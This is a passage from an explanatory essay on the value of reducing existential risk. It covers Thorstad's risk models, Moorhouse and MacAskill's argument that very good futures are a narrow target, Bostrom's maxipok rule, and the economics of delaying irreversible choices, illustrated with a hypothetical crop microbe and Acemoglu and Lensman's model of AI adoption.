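| N³ × v | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

Expansion raises the stakes, but much less when the danger is high, because people will probably die out before expanding far. Reducing the risk in every century also helps less than one might think. Cutting it from 20% to 18% in every century gains only five-ninths of v.

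Under a constant 20% risk, surviving the century is worth 5v. If releasing the microbe adds a 1 in 260 chance of permanent loss, the expected loss is about 0.02v, or two years of everybody's life. The company should therefore release it if it would make this century more than about 2% better for everyone, which something that prevents famines could plausibly do. Under a constant 0.1% risk, the same chance of permanent loss means an expected loss of nearly four centuries, and no harvest could make up for that. If the microbe's benefit lasted as long as civilisation, it would also be larger under the lower risk, but somebody would probably find another way to raise yields long before civilisation ended.

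### Whether the danger will fall

People who think the danger is high can still think that reducing it is enormously valuable, mainly if they expect the danger to end. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the power to destroy themselves but have not learned to control it, and that those that survive become much safer.

Thorstad's model can represent this by letting the risk stay at r for N centuries and then fall permanently to a lower level, s. The safe future is worth v(1 − s)/s to those who reach it. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

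fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The left-hand part is the gain during the dangerous period and can never exceed v. The right-hand part is the extra chance of reaching the safe period, multiplied by what that period is worth. For a 20% risk and a cut of one tenth, the formula gives:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
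|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

The dangerous period has to be short, and the later period has to be very safe. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first person should take great care, because they have a 64% chance of surviving the weekend and living a long life. The second will almost certainly die within the year even if they survive today.

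Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser and that this would greatly reduce the danger. Thorstad replied that neither had explained how it would reduce the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. He took unity as an example. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to act for everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect. That would give it better reasons to spend money on safety, but not thousands of times better.

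In some countries, pollution has risen as people escaped poverty and then fallen as they became rich enough to care about clean air. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that existential risk could follow the same curve. In his 2020 model, the risk rises with the goods people produce for consumption and falls with what they produce for safety. As people get richer, further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they move workers and research into safety. Under some conditions, the risk then falls quickly enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years. But if the danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and safety research soon yields little, a catastrophe may be unavoidable.

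Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils but raises several doubts. Most people who worry about existential risk blame new technology more than consumption, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids from the Earth could also steer them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country would rather let the others pay. A rich country might well refuse the microbe and still fail to pay for monitoring in a poor country whose farmers had accepted it.

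The economic argument is more persuasive against stagnation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that stopping technological development is not safe if a dangerous technology already exists. Ord puts the existential risk from all sources at 1 in 6 over the next century, or about 0.18% a year. If the risk stayed at that rate, a civilisation would last about 550 years on average. Growth could reduce the total risk by bringing safety technology sooner and making people willing to pay more for it. An earlier version of the paper (2024) also argued that faster development leaves people less time at each dangerous stage. It allowed for exceptions when policy fails badly enough or when speed itself creates danger. Releasing a microbe before anyone has tested it could be such an exception.

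Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from all natural risks together at only about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, so removing them would barely change his estimate of 1 in 6 for all risks. Engineered diseases could travel with the settlers. Settlements several light-years apart would have years to prepare for a threat from one another, but people are unlikely to build settlements that far apart within a few centuries.

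The researcher Carl Shulman, whom Pablo quotes in *Duration of the time of perils*, expects several developments to reduce risk together. Cheap detection and sterilisation could stop diseases, small local supply chains could recover quickly from disruption, and AI that shares human goals could block AI that does not. Advanced technology could also make policies permanent, for example by using AI police to enforce a treaty against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Permanent policies would help most because they would prevent new dangers as well as old ones. But they are also very close to lock-in, so a society that relied on them for safety might lose the ability to correct its other mistakes.

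Chappell thinks nobody has to find these arguments convincing. A 1% chance that the future is astronomically valuable makes its expected value astronomical, even if a model in which the stakes are low is 99% likely to be right. Thorstad partly agrees, having accepted in a reply to readers elsewhere that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils could restore astronomical value under many assumptions.

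Thorstad (2025) objects in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* that the strong version combines several unlikely claims: the risk must be very high now, fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stay low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. He does not think 1% is an obvious probability for all of these claims together. Chappell answered that Thorstad's own starting assumptions were just as open to dispute, and that Thorstad was far too sure about what technology could not do in the next few centuries.

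Under the formula, cutting the risk during the safe period to a tenth makes the payoff about ten times larger. The more ambitious scenario therefore adds more to the average than the modest one only if it is more than a tenth as likely. Neither man has shown how quickly the probability falls as the scenario becomes more ambitious.

One of Chappell's readers suggested a risk that falls over time, to roughly 1/N in the Nth century. This has some appeal, since a civilisation that has already survived a million centuries is presumably hard to destroy. Suppose the risk is 1/5 this century, 1/6 in the next, 1/7 in the one after, and so on. The chance of lasting a billion years is then 1 in 2.5 million, and the expected number of surviving centuries over that time is only about 58. Removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth about 1.5v. If the Nth century were also worth N times as much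 as the first, the same reduction would be worth about a million v. On these figures, neither a slowly falling risk nor expansion under constant risk adds very much alone to the value of reducing risk, but together they increase it enormously.

### Discounting, present people and the risk of suffering

Economists usually give future benefits less weight than present ones. One good reason is that people may not be around to enjoy them, which Thorstad's model already takes into account. The assumed extinction risk matters greatly. *Extinction risk and longtermism* compares the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year with Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this figure is at least ten times too high. At a constant annual risk of 0.1%, civilisation would last another 1,000 years on average; at 0.01%, it would last 10,000.

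*Pure time preference* means counting a benefit for less simply because it comes later. Bostrom thought his argument could survive some pure time preference, but the rate would have to be very low. At 1% a year, a life 500 years from now counts for less than a hundredth of a life today, and 10³⁸ lives 10,000 years from now count for less than one life today. Many philosophers reject pure time preference because a person's date of birth seems no better a reason to ignore their suffering than their place of birth.

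A different objection is that creating happy people has no value in itself. On this *person-affecting* view, people have duties to those who exist or will exist anyway, but they wrong nobody by not creating more people. Extinction would still be terrible, since Bostrom estimated in 2003 that it would take an average of 40 years of life from each of six billion people, a loss on a similar scale to those from poverty and disease. He added that if present people had even a 1% chance of living long enough to enjoy an expansive future, they might have an enormous amount to lose. But they would need new technology to arrive before they died, so they would have to balance speed against safety.

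On this view, Parfit's two wars are much closer in badness, and the chance of a collapse matters more than whether it is permanent. The microbe example assumed a 2% chance of a worldwide collapse. If that collapse killed 90% of today's eight billion people, the expected toll would be 144 million deaths. The company could see that this was far too dangerous without having any opinion about the distant future. The disagreement over unborn people matters much more when there is a small risk of permanent harm, or when prevention takes money from people who are hungry now.

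An expansive future might also spread suffering. A civilisation with 10³⁸ digital minds could treat most of them terribly. *Humanity's vast future and its implications for cause prioritization* argues for improving the long-term future by reducing risks of astronomical suffering ("s-risks"). *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) considers the case where people have no idea whether the long-term future will be good or bad overall. It finds that under a strong form of this ignorance, reducing existential risk does less good per dollar than certain global health charities.

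A small change in the odds that a large future will be good can switch its expected value from positive to negative. If the only possibilities were a good future of 10³⁰ lives and an equally large bad one, a 51% chance of the good one would give an expected value of 2% of the total, equivalent to 2 × 10²⁸ good lives. A 49% chance would give a negative value of the same size. No one can estimate the odds that precisely, so the size of the future is a poor guide to action without better evidence of its quality. The differences between futures in which humanity survives are therefore as important as survival itself. Extinction would still be no solution, since it would kill everyone alive and remove any chance of improving what came later.

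### The charge of a techno-utopian ideal

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make the more basic objection that the definition of existential risk includes one particular hope for the future. They call the dominant way of studying existential risk the techno-utopian approach. It combines the beliefs that posthuman lives could be much better than present ones, that the best outcome has the greatest total wellbeing, and that people have an overwhelming duty to secure that outcome.

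Bostrom later counted a permanent failure to reach technological maturity, the highest feasible control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a fair and sustainable society that lasts a billion years without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Many people would call that society a success. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judges acts by their results. Total utilitarians are only some of the consequentialists. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unusual view can be correct, but think it risky for a small and powerful group to rely on one when its advice could affect everyone.

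Two outcomes can belong to the same category without being equally bad, just as losing a finger and losing a leg are both permanent injuries but not equally serious. Reporting a single probability of existential catastrophe hides this difference. The word "potential" in the usual definition hides it too, because people disagree about what humanity's potential is. Cremer and Kemp also accept that other moral views give reasons to prevent extinction, such as obligations between generations, but they deny that those reasons support giving the far future overwhelming priority.

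They recommend separating the study of extinction and catastrophe from judgements about which societies are best, and giving many more people a say in those judgements. The company could apply this by reporting separate figures for the chance that the microbe causes mass death, human extinction, a collapse without recovery, and a permanent halt to technological progress. A farmer who wants her grandchildren to live much as she does could then ignore the last figure, while someone who hopes people will settle the stars could give it great weight.

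## Measuring how narrow the range of very good futures is

Even if the company never releases the microbe, nobody fights a nuclear war, and humanity comes through the century intact, our descendants could still end up with far less than they might have had. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that this would happen by default, because only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best that people could achieve. If this is right, people could lose most of what they hoped for without anything that looked like a disaster.

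### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

Moorhouse and MacAskill define a *best feasible future* as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so that only one future in 10,000 would turn out better. They give it a value of 1 and near-term extinction a value of 0. A *mostly-great future* has at least half the value of a best feasible one, and a *eutopia*, or near-best future, has at least 90%.

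They use a gamble to place every other future on this scale. Take some future F, and imagine a gamble that gives a best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. If the gamble is exactly as good as getting F for certain, then

v(F) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A future is worth 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. This compares only how good the prospects are, so someone could accept it and still think it very wrong to take such a gamble on everyone's behalf. The method also requires a moral view that can rank any two prospects, so Moorhouse and MacAskill leave out views on which some futures can't be compared.

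Measured this way, the claim in MacAskill and finm's *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025) is surprising (finm is Moorhouse's username). They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, free to live as they like, with no war, hardly any animal suffering and a restored natural world. They ask readers to compare this with a gamble that has a 10% chance of a truly best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. They admit that intuition strongly favours the common-sense utopia, but they think the intuition is mistaken.

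This is hard to establish because the scale consists only of judgements about gambles. A reader who still rejects the gamble after careful thought values the common-sense utopia at more than 0.1, and has not misread the scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill need arguments that would change that judgement, and they offer two. The first is that a single moral mistake could ruin an otherwise excellent future, and the second is that most plausible theories of value are demanding.

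### How one mistake could lose most of the value

Future societies may run vast numbers of digital minds. If their owners can treat them as ordinary software, these minds may have much worse lives than they could have had. Switching them off may also be an enormous harm, if death is bad in itself. But if every digital mind gets a vote, they could soon outnumber human voters and run society, which would be a catastrophe if human values have special importance.

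There is no safe way to divide up space either. First come, first served could give nearly everything beyond the solar system to a few quick, ruthless people. Equal shares for everyone alive at the time would prevent that, but many owners might waste their shares or use them to do harm. Some environmentalists would want to leave most of space as a nature reserve, while other people would regard billions of empty planets as a terrible waste.

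The inhabitants of such a future might be perfectly content with it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people today already live with a similar mistake. Technology has made them far richer than their ancestors, yet tens of billions of farm animals live in misery every year, and this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

To show how one flaw can do so much damage, they treat the value of the future as a product of N factors:

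V = X₁ × X₂ × … × X_N

*No Easy Eutopia* models the value of a future as the product of several factors, each independent of the others and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. One very low factor makes the whole product low, somewhat as a field with plenty of water but no nitrogen grows almost nothing. In one example, the six factors are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021 because of the 0.03.

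The average of each factor is one half, and the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages, so

E(V) = (1/2)ᴺ

With five factors, this is 1/32, or about 0.03. Three in four futures score below 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores above 0.48.

These are raw scores, where 1 means every factor is perfect. The definition of a best feasible future uses the 99.99th percentile, which in this model is a raw score of about 0.64. Relative to that score, the average future is worth about 5%, half of all futures are worth less than 1.5%, and about one in 160 is mostly great.

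### Comparing survival with flourishing

If most futures are like this, improving the futures in which people survive could matter more than making survival more likely. MacAskill calls these two aims Flourishing and Surviving. Surviving (S) is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing (F) is the average value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a fraction of the value of a best feasible future. The expected value of the future is then S × F.

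In MacAskill's illustration, which is close to his own view, the chance of survival is 80% and the average surviving future is worth 10% of a best feasible one, so the expected value is 8%. With perfect survival, no such catastrophe would happen this century but the mix of surviving futures would stay the same, so the expected value would rise to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. With perfect flourishing, every surviving future would be as good as a best feasible one but the chance of catastrophe would still be 20%, so the expected value would rise to 80%, a gain of 72 points.

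| Chance of survival | Average value if people survive | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

Perfect flourishing is a more ambitious goal than perfect survival. People could come close to perfect survival by preventing a fairly short list of catastrophes, but perfect flourishing would require guaranteeing an outcome that, by definition, has about one chance in 10,000 of happening. The table therefore shows the size of each problem, not how much a year's work on either would achieve.

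MacAskill calls the doubt about whether anyone can improve flourishing the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that work on flourishing and work on survival are of roughly similar priority. On his first set of numbers, a project that removed a tenth of the risk to survival would gain 0.2 points. A project on flourishing would match that by closing about 0.3% of the gap between 10% and 100%, but it is hard to say which part of the gap a project could close, or how anyone would know it had.

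He has two further reasons to favour flourishing. First, most people already want to avoid catastrophes that might kill them and their families, so work on the quality of the distant future gets much less attention. Second, a world that only just avoids extinction is probably badly coordinated, so its future is likely to be worth less than average, and saving that world would gain less than the table suggests.

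### Changing the model

The product model is deliberately simple, and its results depend heavily on its assumptions. In every row of the table below, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, but the number of factors and the way they combine vary. The best feasible future in each row is the 99.99th percentile of that row's model.

| How the factors combine | Average future, as a share of a best feasible one | Chance of a mostly-great future |
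|---|---|---|
| Multiply two independent factors | 25% | 16% |
| Multiply five independent factors | 5% | 0.6% |
| Multiply ten independent factors | 0.9% | 0.08% |
| Multiply five factors that always have the same value | 17% | 13% |
| Average five independent factors | 55% | 62% |

Replacing the product with an average makes mostly-great futures about a hundred times more likely, even though the factors themselves are no better. The range of mostly-great futures is therefore narrow almost entirely because the factors are multiplied. Multiplying is reasonable for some pairs of factors, since a galaxy full of beings who feel nothing may be worth nothing however large it is. It is less clearly reasonable for others, such as equality and scientific knowledge, because a very unequal society could still know a great deal, and many people would value that knowledge.

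Adding also seems right when different groups control different places. If one field has no nitrogen, the farmer loses that field's harvest but keeps the rest. Suppose that a hundred groups each control an equal region of space, and that the five factors vary independently in every region. The total would nearly always be close to 3% of the theoretical maximum, and even its 99.99th percentile would be about 6%. The average future would be worth more than half of a best feasible one, even though no region had improved. A best feasible future is therefore a slightly awkward measure, because it depends on how widely the possible outcomes vary as well as on how good they could be.

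The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A society that reasons carefully about digital minds would probably reason carefully about space too. If all five factors always had the same value, the average raw score would rise from 1/32 to 1/6. In the discussion of the summary, Moorhouse quotes another essay in the series, which points out that increasing the correlation between factors can greatly improve the expected value of the future without improving any single factor on average.

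Carl Shulman raised a different problem in the same discussion. If value depends on very many factors, people who improve a few of them will still get many others wrong, and the future will still be an extreme failure. Raising its value from a ten-billionth to a billionth of the best possible would be a tenfold increase but would achieve hardly anything. Shulman thought there was far more to gain in worlds where things tend to go right, by preventing them from being spoiled by something such as a whimsical permanent dictatorship.

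The model supports Shulman. Making one factor perfect doubles the average raw score, adding (1/2)ᴺ. The gain is 0.25 with two factors, 0.03 with five, and less than 10⁻²⁷ with a hundred. MacAskill replied that the best opportunities may lie where value is a product of only a few factors, or where society has already got all but one of them right. This is a fair answer, but it means that a very narrow target is a poor reason for optimism about improving the future. Flourishing has the most room for improvement in the case with a ratio of 9,801 in the earlier table, but people could also have the least hope of achieving much of it there.

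No future in the model is worse than extinction, because no factor can fall below zero. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures very unlikely or safe to ignore. Including them could change the answer completely. Suppose a tenth of the futures in which humanity survives are bad, and that bad futures are as large on average as good ones. If bad things count the same as good things, the average value falls by a fifth. MacAskill tentatively gives suffering and other bads between 4 and 10 times the weight of goods. At 4 times, the average falls by half, and at 10 times it drops below zero. Raising the chance of survival would then make things worse on average, unless people also made bad futures rarer.

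### Views on which the target is wide

Someone might accept all this and still think that value has an upper bound, and that a happy, free society of a hundred billion people would come close to it. If value stopped rising at a raw score of 0.01, for example, about half of the futures in the five-factor model would be as good as possible.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call views like this "easygoing" and the others "fussy". On the clearest fussy views, value has no upper bound, and twice the resources can produce twice the value. A society that filled the Milky Way would then achieve only about one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because people could affect about 20 billion galaxies. It would also have to use its resources in nearly the best way, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think it likely that the best uses are far better than most others. Their evidence includes a survey in which more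 than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next, but this is rather weak support for a claim about the best uses of resources on that scale.

A view that puts a bound on value is not always easygoing. If the bound applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. A curve looks almost straight over a short enough stretch, so value would again rise roughly in proportion to the resources people used. A bounded view avoids this only if the bound applies to the difference humanity makes.

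Even then, much depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose it bounds the two separately and adds the results. If one common-sense utopia gets halfway to the upper bound, an equal amount of misery gets halfway to the lower one. A civilisation spread across 10²² stars would then fail to be mostly great if as little as one part in 10²² of its resources produced misery. The same share of the world's roughly $400 trillion of wealth would be about four millionths of a cent.

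Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the bound avoids this. But then a future with a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of happiness would be no better than extinction, and adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly great. A reader called OscarD suggested multiplying average welfare by a function of population that levels off, so that one more happy galaxy would hardly matter. MacAskill agreed that this solved the problem but replied that it had others, and that it would probably favour near-term extinction, because misery would keep getting worse with scale while happiness would not keep getting better.

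Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are a small and rather implausible group. They make a good case that such views are hard to state precisely. But their own alternatives have conclusions that most people would find at least as strange, such as preferring a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. People who are unsure which view is right can't simply average them. If someone gives equal credence to one unbounded view, on which the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, and two bounded ones, on which it is worth 0.8, the average is about 0.53. But that assumes the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Under the same assumption, if astronomers discovered that the universe was a billion times larger, they would have to give the unbounded view about a billionth of its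 previous weight in choices between futures of a fixed size, which seems absurd.

### Whether people could aim at the target

Almost no arrangement of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers try to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, considers whether people might similarly reach a narrow range of very good futures by aiming for it. The product model leaves out this deliberate effort because it draws each factor at random.

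The most hopeful possibility is that nearly everyone comes to agree on what is good and wants to bring it about. People already agree about health and wealth, and with help from very capable AI they could think about ethics for much longer than any philosopher has. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would be enough. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them while disagreeing about what to use them for. Small disagreements may also grow, just as two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

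They also doubt that the truth about ethics would lead people to agree. If there are objective moral facts, they may be so strange that people refuse to act on them or avoid learning them. If there are none, there is little reason to expect people with different starting points to agree in enough detail. Greater wealth might leave people more to spend on doing good after they had satisfied their own wants, but billionaires now give away only about 6% of what their fortunes could earn in a year.

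Trade looks more promising, because it can work even if few people care about the good. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority wants the greatest possible total happiness. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have all the other galaxies, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Trade works less well between two groups that both want as many galaxies as possible for different purposes.

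Bargaining also creates an opportunity for threats. Somebody who does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. If people used 1% of all resources to carry out such threats, and good and bad things counted equally, the future would lose at most about 2 percentage points of its value. If bad things counted a hundred times as much as good things, the future as a whole would be worse than nothing.

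MacAskill had earlier estimated the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to 5% to 10%. The change is encouraging, but the comparison with survival depends heavily on this number, which nobody can measure. At an 80% chance of survival, the ratio between the two gains is 396 if the average surviving future is worth 1%, and 36 if it is worth 10%.

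A reader in the discussion thread argued that if people will probably miss the best futures whatever they do, they should concentrate on making society better at improving itself, and settle for a very good future that is easier to reach and hard to lose. This gets some support from Moorhouse's warning in the thread that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could be far better than today's world, and all its joy and freedom would be real, even though it may sound barren.

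### What happens to Bostrom's maxipok rule

Bostrom's rule of thumb, *maxipok*, is that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule gives no weight to a small improvement in a future that is already OK. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that following the rule can therefore mean choosing the worse of two options.

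In its main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. Governments could remove the risk by forming a strong world government, but this would permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5%. Write P for the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K for the average value if people do. If b is doing nothing and x is forming the government, then

change in value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

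The first part is the gain from a lower risk of catastrophe, and the second is the change in the quality of the future. If K_b is 1, the first part is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the second is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The total is −0.04, so the world government makes things worse, yet under maxipok we should choose it.

Maxipok would be nearly always right if almost every future were either close to worthless or close to a single very high value. Bostrom defended something like this. He acknowledged that the idea of existential risk is less useful if the value of futures varies continuously, but suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best path. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care. It adds that different groups may divide space between them, so the future could have almost any value, depending on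 how much space each group controlled.

One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, was not convinced by this last point. The commenter argued that if space were divided among a vast number of groups, their successes and failures would average out, and most surviving futures would have similar total value. Surviving until the division would then be the important thing. Another commenter objected that Bostrom had offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, so a few cases where it fails do not refute it. Critics would have to show that people would do better by following some other rule. The same commenter suggested weakening Bostrom's assumption to say that most permanent changes for the worse would leave less than 10% of the value people could otherwise have had, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes.

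The weaker version fits surprisingly well with the product model. In the five-factor model, more than 99% of surviving futures have less than half the value of a best feasible one. An event that made such a shortfall permanent would destroy most of humanity's potential, so it would count as an existential catastrophe, which maxipok requires people to prevent. Much of the apparent conflict between maxipok and work on flourishing therefore depends on what people mean by "OK". If they mean only that civilisation survives in reasonable order, maxipok excludes nearly everything that Moorhouse and MacAskill care about, but if they mean a mostly-great future, it excludes only smaller losses, such as the 5% in the example.

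A third commenter pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or procedures to make permanent. This is a strong practical reason to keep the rule. Suppose governments could remove the microbe's 1 in 260 chance of permanent loss by setting up a permanent world authority over farming. The authority would be worthwhile, by the formula, only if it made the rest of the future less than about 0.4% worse. Nobody can estimate the value of the future that precisely, but people could still see that being unable to abolish the authority would be a serious drawback.

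## Deciding whether to act now or wait

A company can put off releasing its microbe until next year, but it cannot take the microbe back after releasing it. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, at first for wild land and more recently for AI. They broadly agree that people should be slower to do something irreversible if they will soon know more about it. They disagree about how much slower, and some think that delay is often the greater danger.

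### The irreversibility effect

In the early 1970s, the economist Claude Henry studied plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. The planners could delay the road and still build it later, but they could not get the forests back after building it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, proved that planners who replace uncertain costs and benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. This is true even if they are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average result. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, reached a similar conclusion about projects that permanently damage the environment. Economists call this the *irreversibility effect*. If people will learn more later, a positive expected value is not enough to justify an irreversible act now.

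The microbe shows why. Suppose it would be useful for two periods. If it is safe, it yields a benefit of 10 in each period, and if it is harmful, releasing it causes a loss of 100. The company thinks there is a 10% chance of harm, and waiting one period would reveal the truth. Ignoring any discount for time, the two choices are worth

Release now: 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8

Wait: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

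Waiting is better than releasing the microbe now, even though release would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test because 8 is more than zero. Waiting gives up one good harvest if the microbe is safe, but it avoids the whole loss if the microbe is harmful.

If the chance of harm is p, releasing now is worth 20 − 120p, which is positive when p is below 1/6. Waiting is worth 10 − 10p, so releasing now is better than waiting only when p is below 1/11. If p is between 1/11 and 1/6 (roughly 9% and 17%), a company that asks only whether release does more good than harm will release too early.

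The gap between the two tests widens if the microbe would be useful for longer:

| Periods of use | Release has positive expected value if the chance of harm is below | Release beats waiting if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/11 |
| 20 | 2/3 | 1/11 |

Waiting means giving up one harvest, however many follow, so the last column does not change. With 20 periods of use, a microbe could pass the ordinary test even if it was more likely than not to be harmful. A very large long-run benefit is therefore a poor reason to hurry if most of it will still be available after the wait.

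*Quasi-option value* is the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD gives three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. In the two-period example, a company that waited and learned nothing would not release the microbe, because a single harvest would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so waiting would be worth nothing. With learning, waiting is worth 9. The quasi-option value is therefore 9, and releasing the microbe immediately has to be worth more than that to be the better choice.

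Investment economists use "option value" in a different sense, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how the two are related. Quasi-option value is the value that learning adds if people wait. The investment version is the net gain from being able to wait, which in the example is 9 − 8 = 1. Both lead to the same choice if people use them correctly. But someone who subtracted the 1 from the 8 and got a positive 7 would wrongly decide to release the microbe.

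The simplest rule to apply is probably from *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980), which concluded that investors should go ahead only when deferring a project costs more than the expected value of the information they would gain. For the microbe, waiting gives up a 90% chance of a harvest worth 10, an expected loss of 9. The information avoids a 10% chance of losing 100, an expected saving of 10. The company should therefore wait, though the margin is small.

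### When the effect fails

If the company would learn nothing by waiting, releasing the microbe now is the better choice. At a 10% chance of harm, releasing now is worth 8 and waiting is worth nothing, because the company would face the same uncertainty later with only one harvest left to gain. This could easily happen. If the harm appears only after decades in open soil, the company will learn nothing about it by keeping the microbe in a freezer for a year.

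Most trials are somewhere in between. Suppose a trial never condemns a safe microbe but detects a harmful one only with probability c. Waiting still costs 9, and the information is now worth 10 × c, so the trial is worthwhile only if c is above 90%. A trial that caught four out of five harmful microbes would not justify the lost harvest. A less sensitive trial is enough when the danger is greater. With a 20% chance of harm and 20 periods of use, a trial that caught 40% of harmful microbes would be just good enough.

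The effect can also fail when people choose how much to do instead of whether to do it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the earlier conclusions need changing if a developer can choose any level of development between none and all. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, and that it will hold whenever information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. It also finds that the effect fails if people have a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning that they strongly dislike having much more in one year than in another. This is probably because the prospect of better information leads people to expect to be better off later. Those who want steady consumption will try to enjoy some of that improvement now, perhaps by using up more of something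 they cannot replace.

### Going gradually

Sometimes people can learn about a technology only by using it. If waiting taught the company nothing, it might first plant a tenth of the land, for a benefit of 1 if the microbe is safe and a loss of 10 if it is harmful. If that revealed the truth, the company could plant everything in the second period or stop. The plan would be worth

0.9 × (1 + 10) − 0.1 × 10 = 8.9

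which is better than releasing everywhere at once. But the harm has to stay on a tenth of the land. That might be true of a strain that needs a rare chemical to live, but it would not be true of the example microbe.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modeled how quickly an economy should adopt a technology like generative AI. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, a disaster arrives at a random time, the damage is proportional to the technology's productivity at that point, and some sectors cannot switch back. Nobody knows beforehand whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In their main example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes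 20 years on average to arrive. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

If the two technologies suit a sector equally well, the sector should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1) × Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Here Q_N and Q_O are the productivity of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The left-hand side is the extra output the sector gets this year. On the right, μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the chance per year that it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is what a trapped sector loses from then on: the output the old technology would have produced, plus the damage (d times the new technology's output) minus the new technology's output.

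The least harmful sectors should therefore switch to the new technology first, and adoption should usually start slowly and speed up later. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that the old technology grows at 2% a year, that people discount the future at 4%, that damage ranges from one to five times output, and that half of the sectors using the new technology get stuck with it. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

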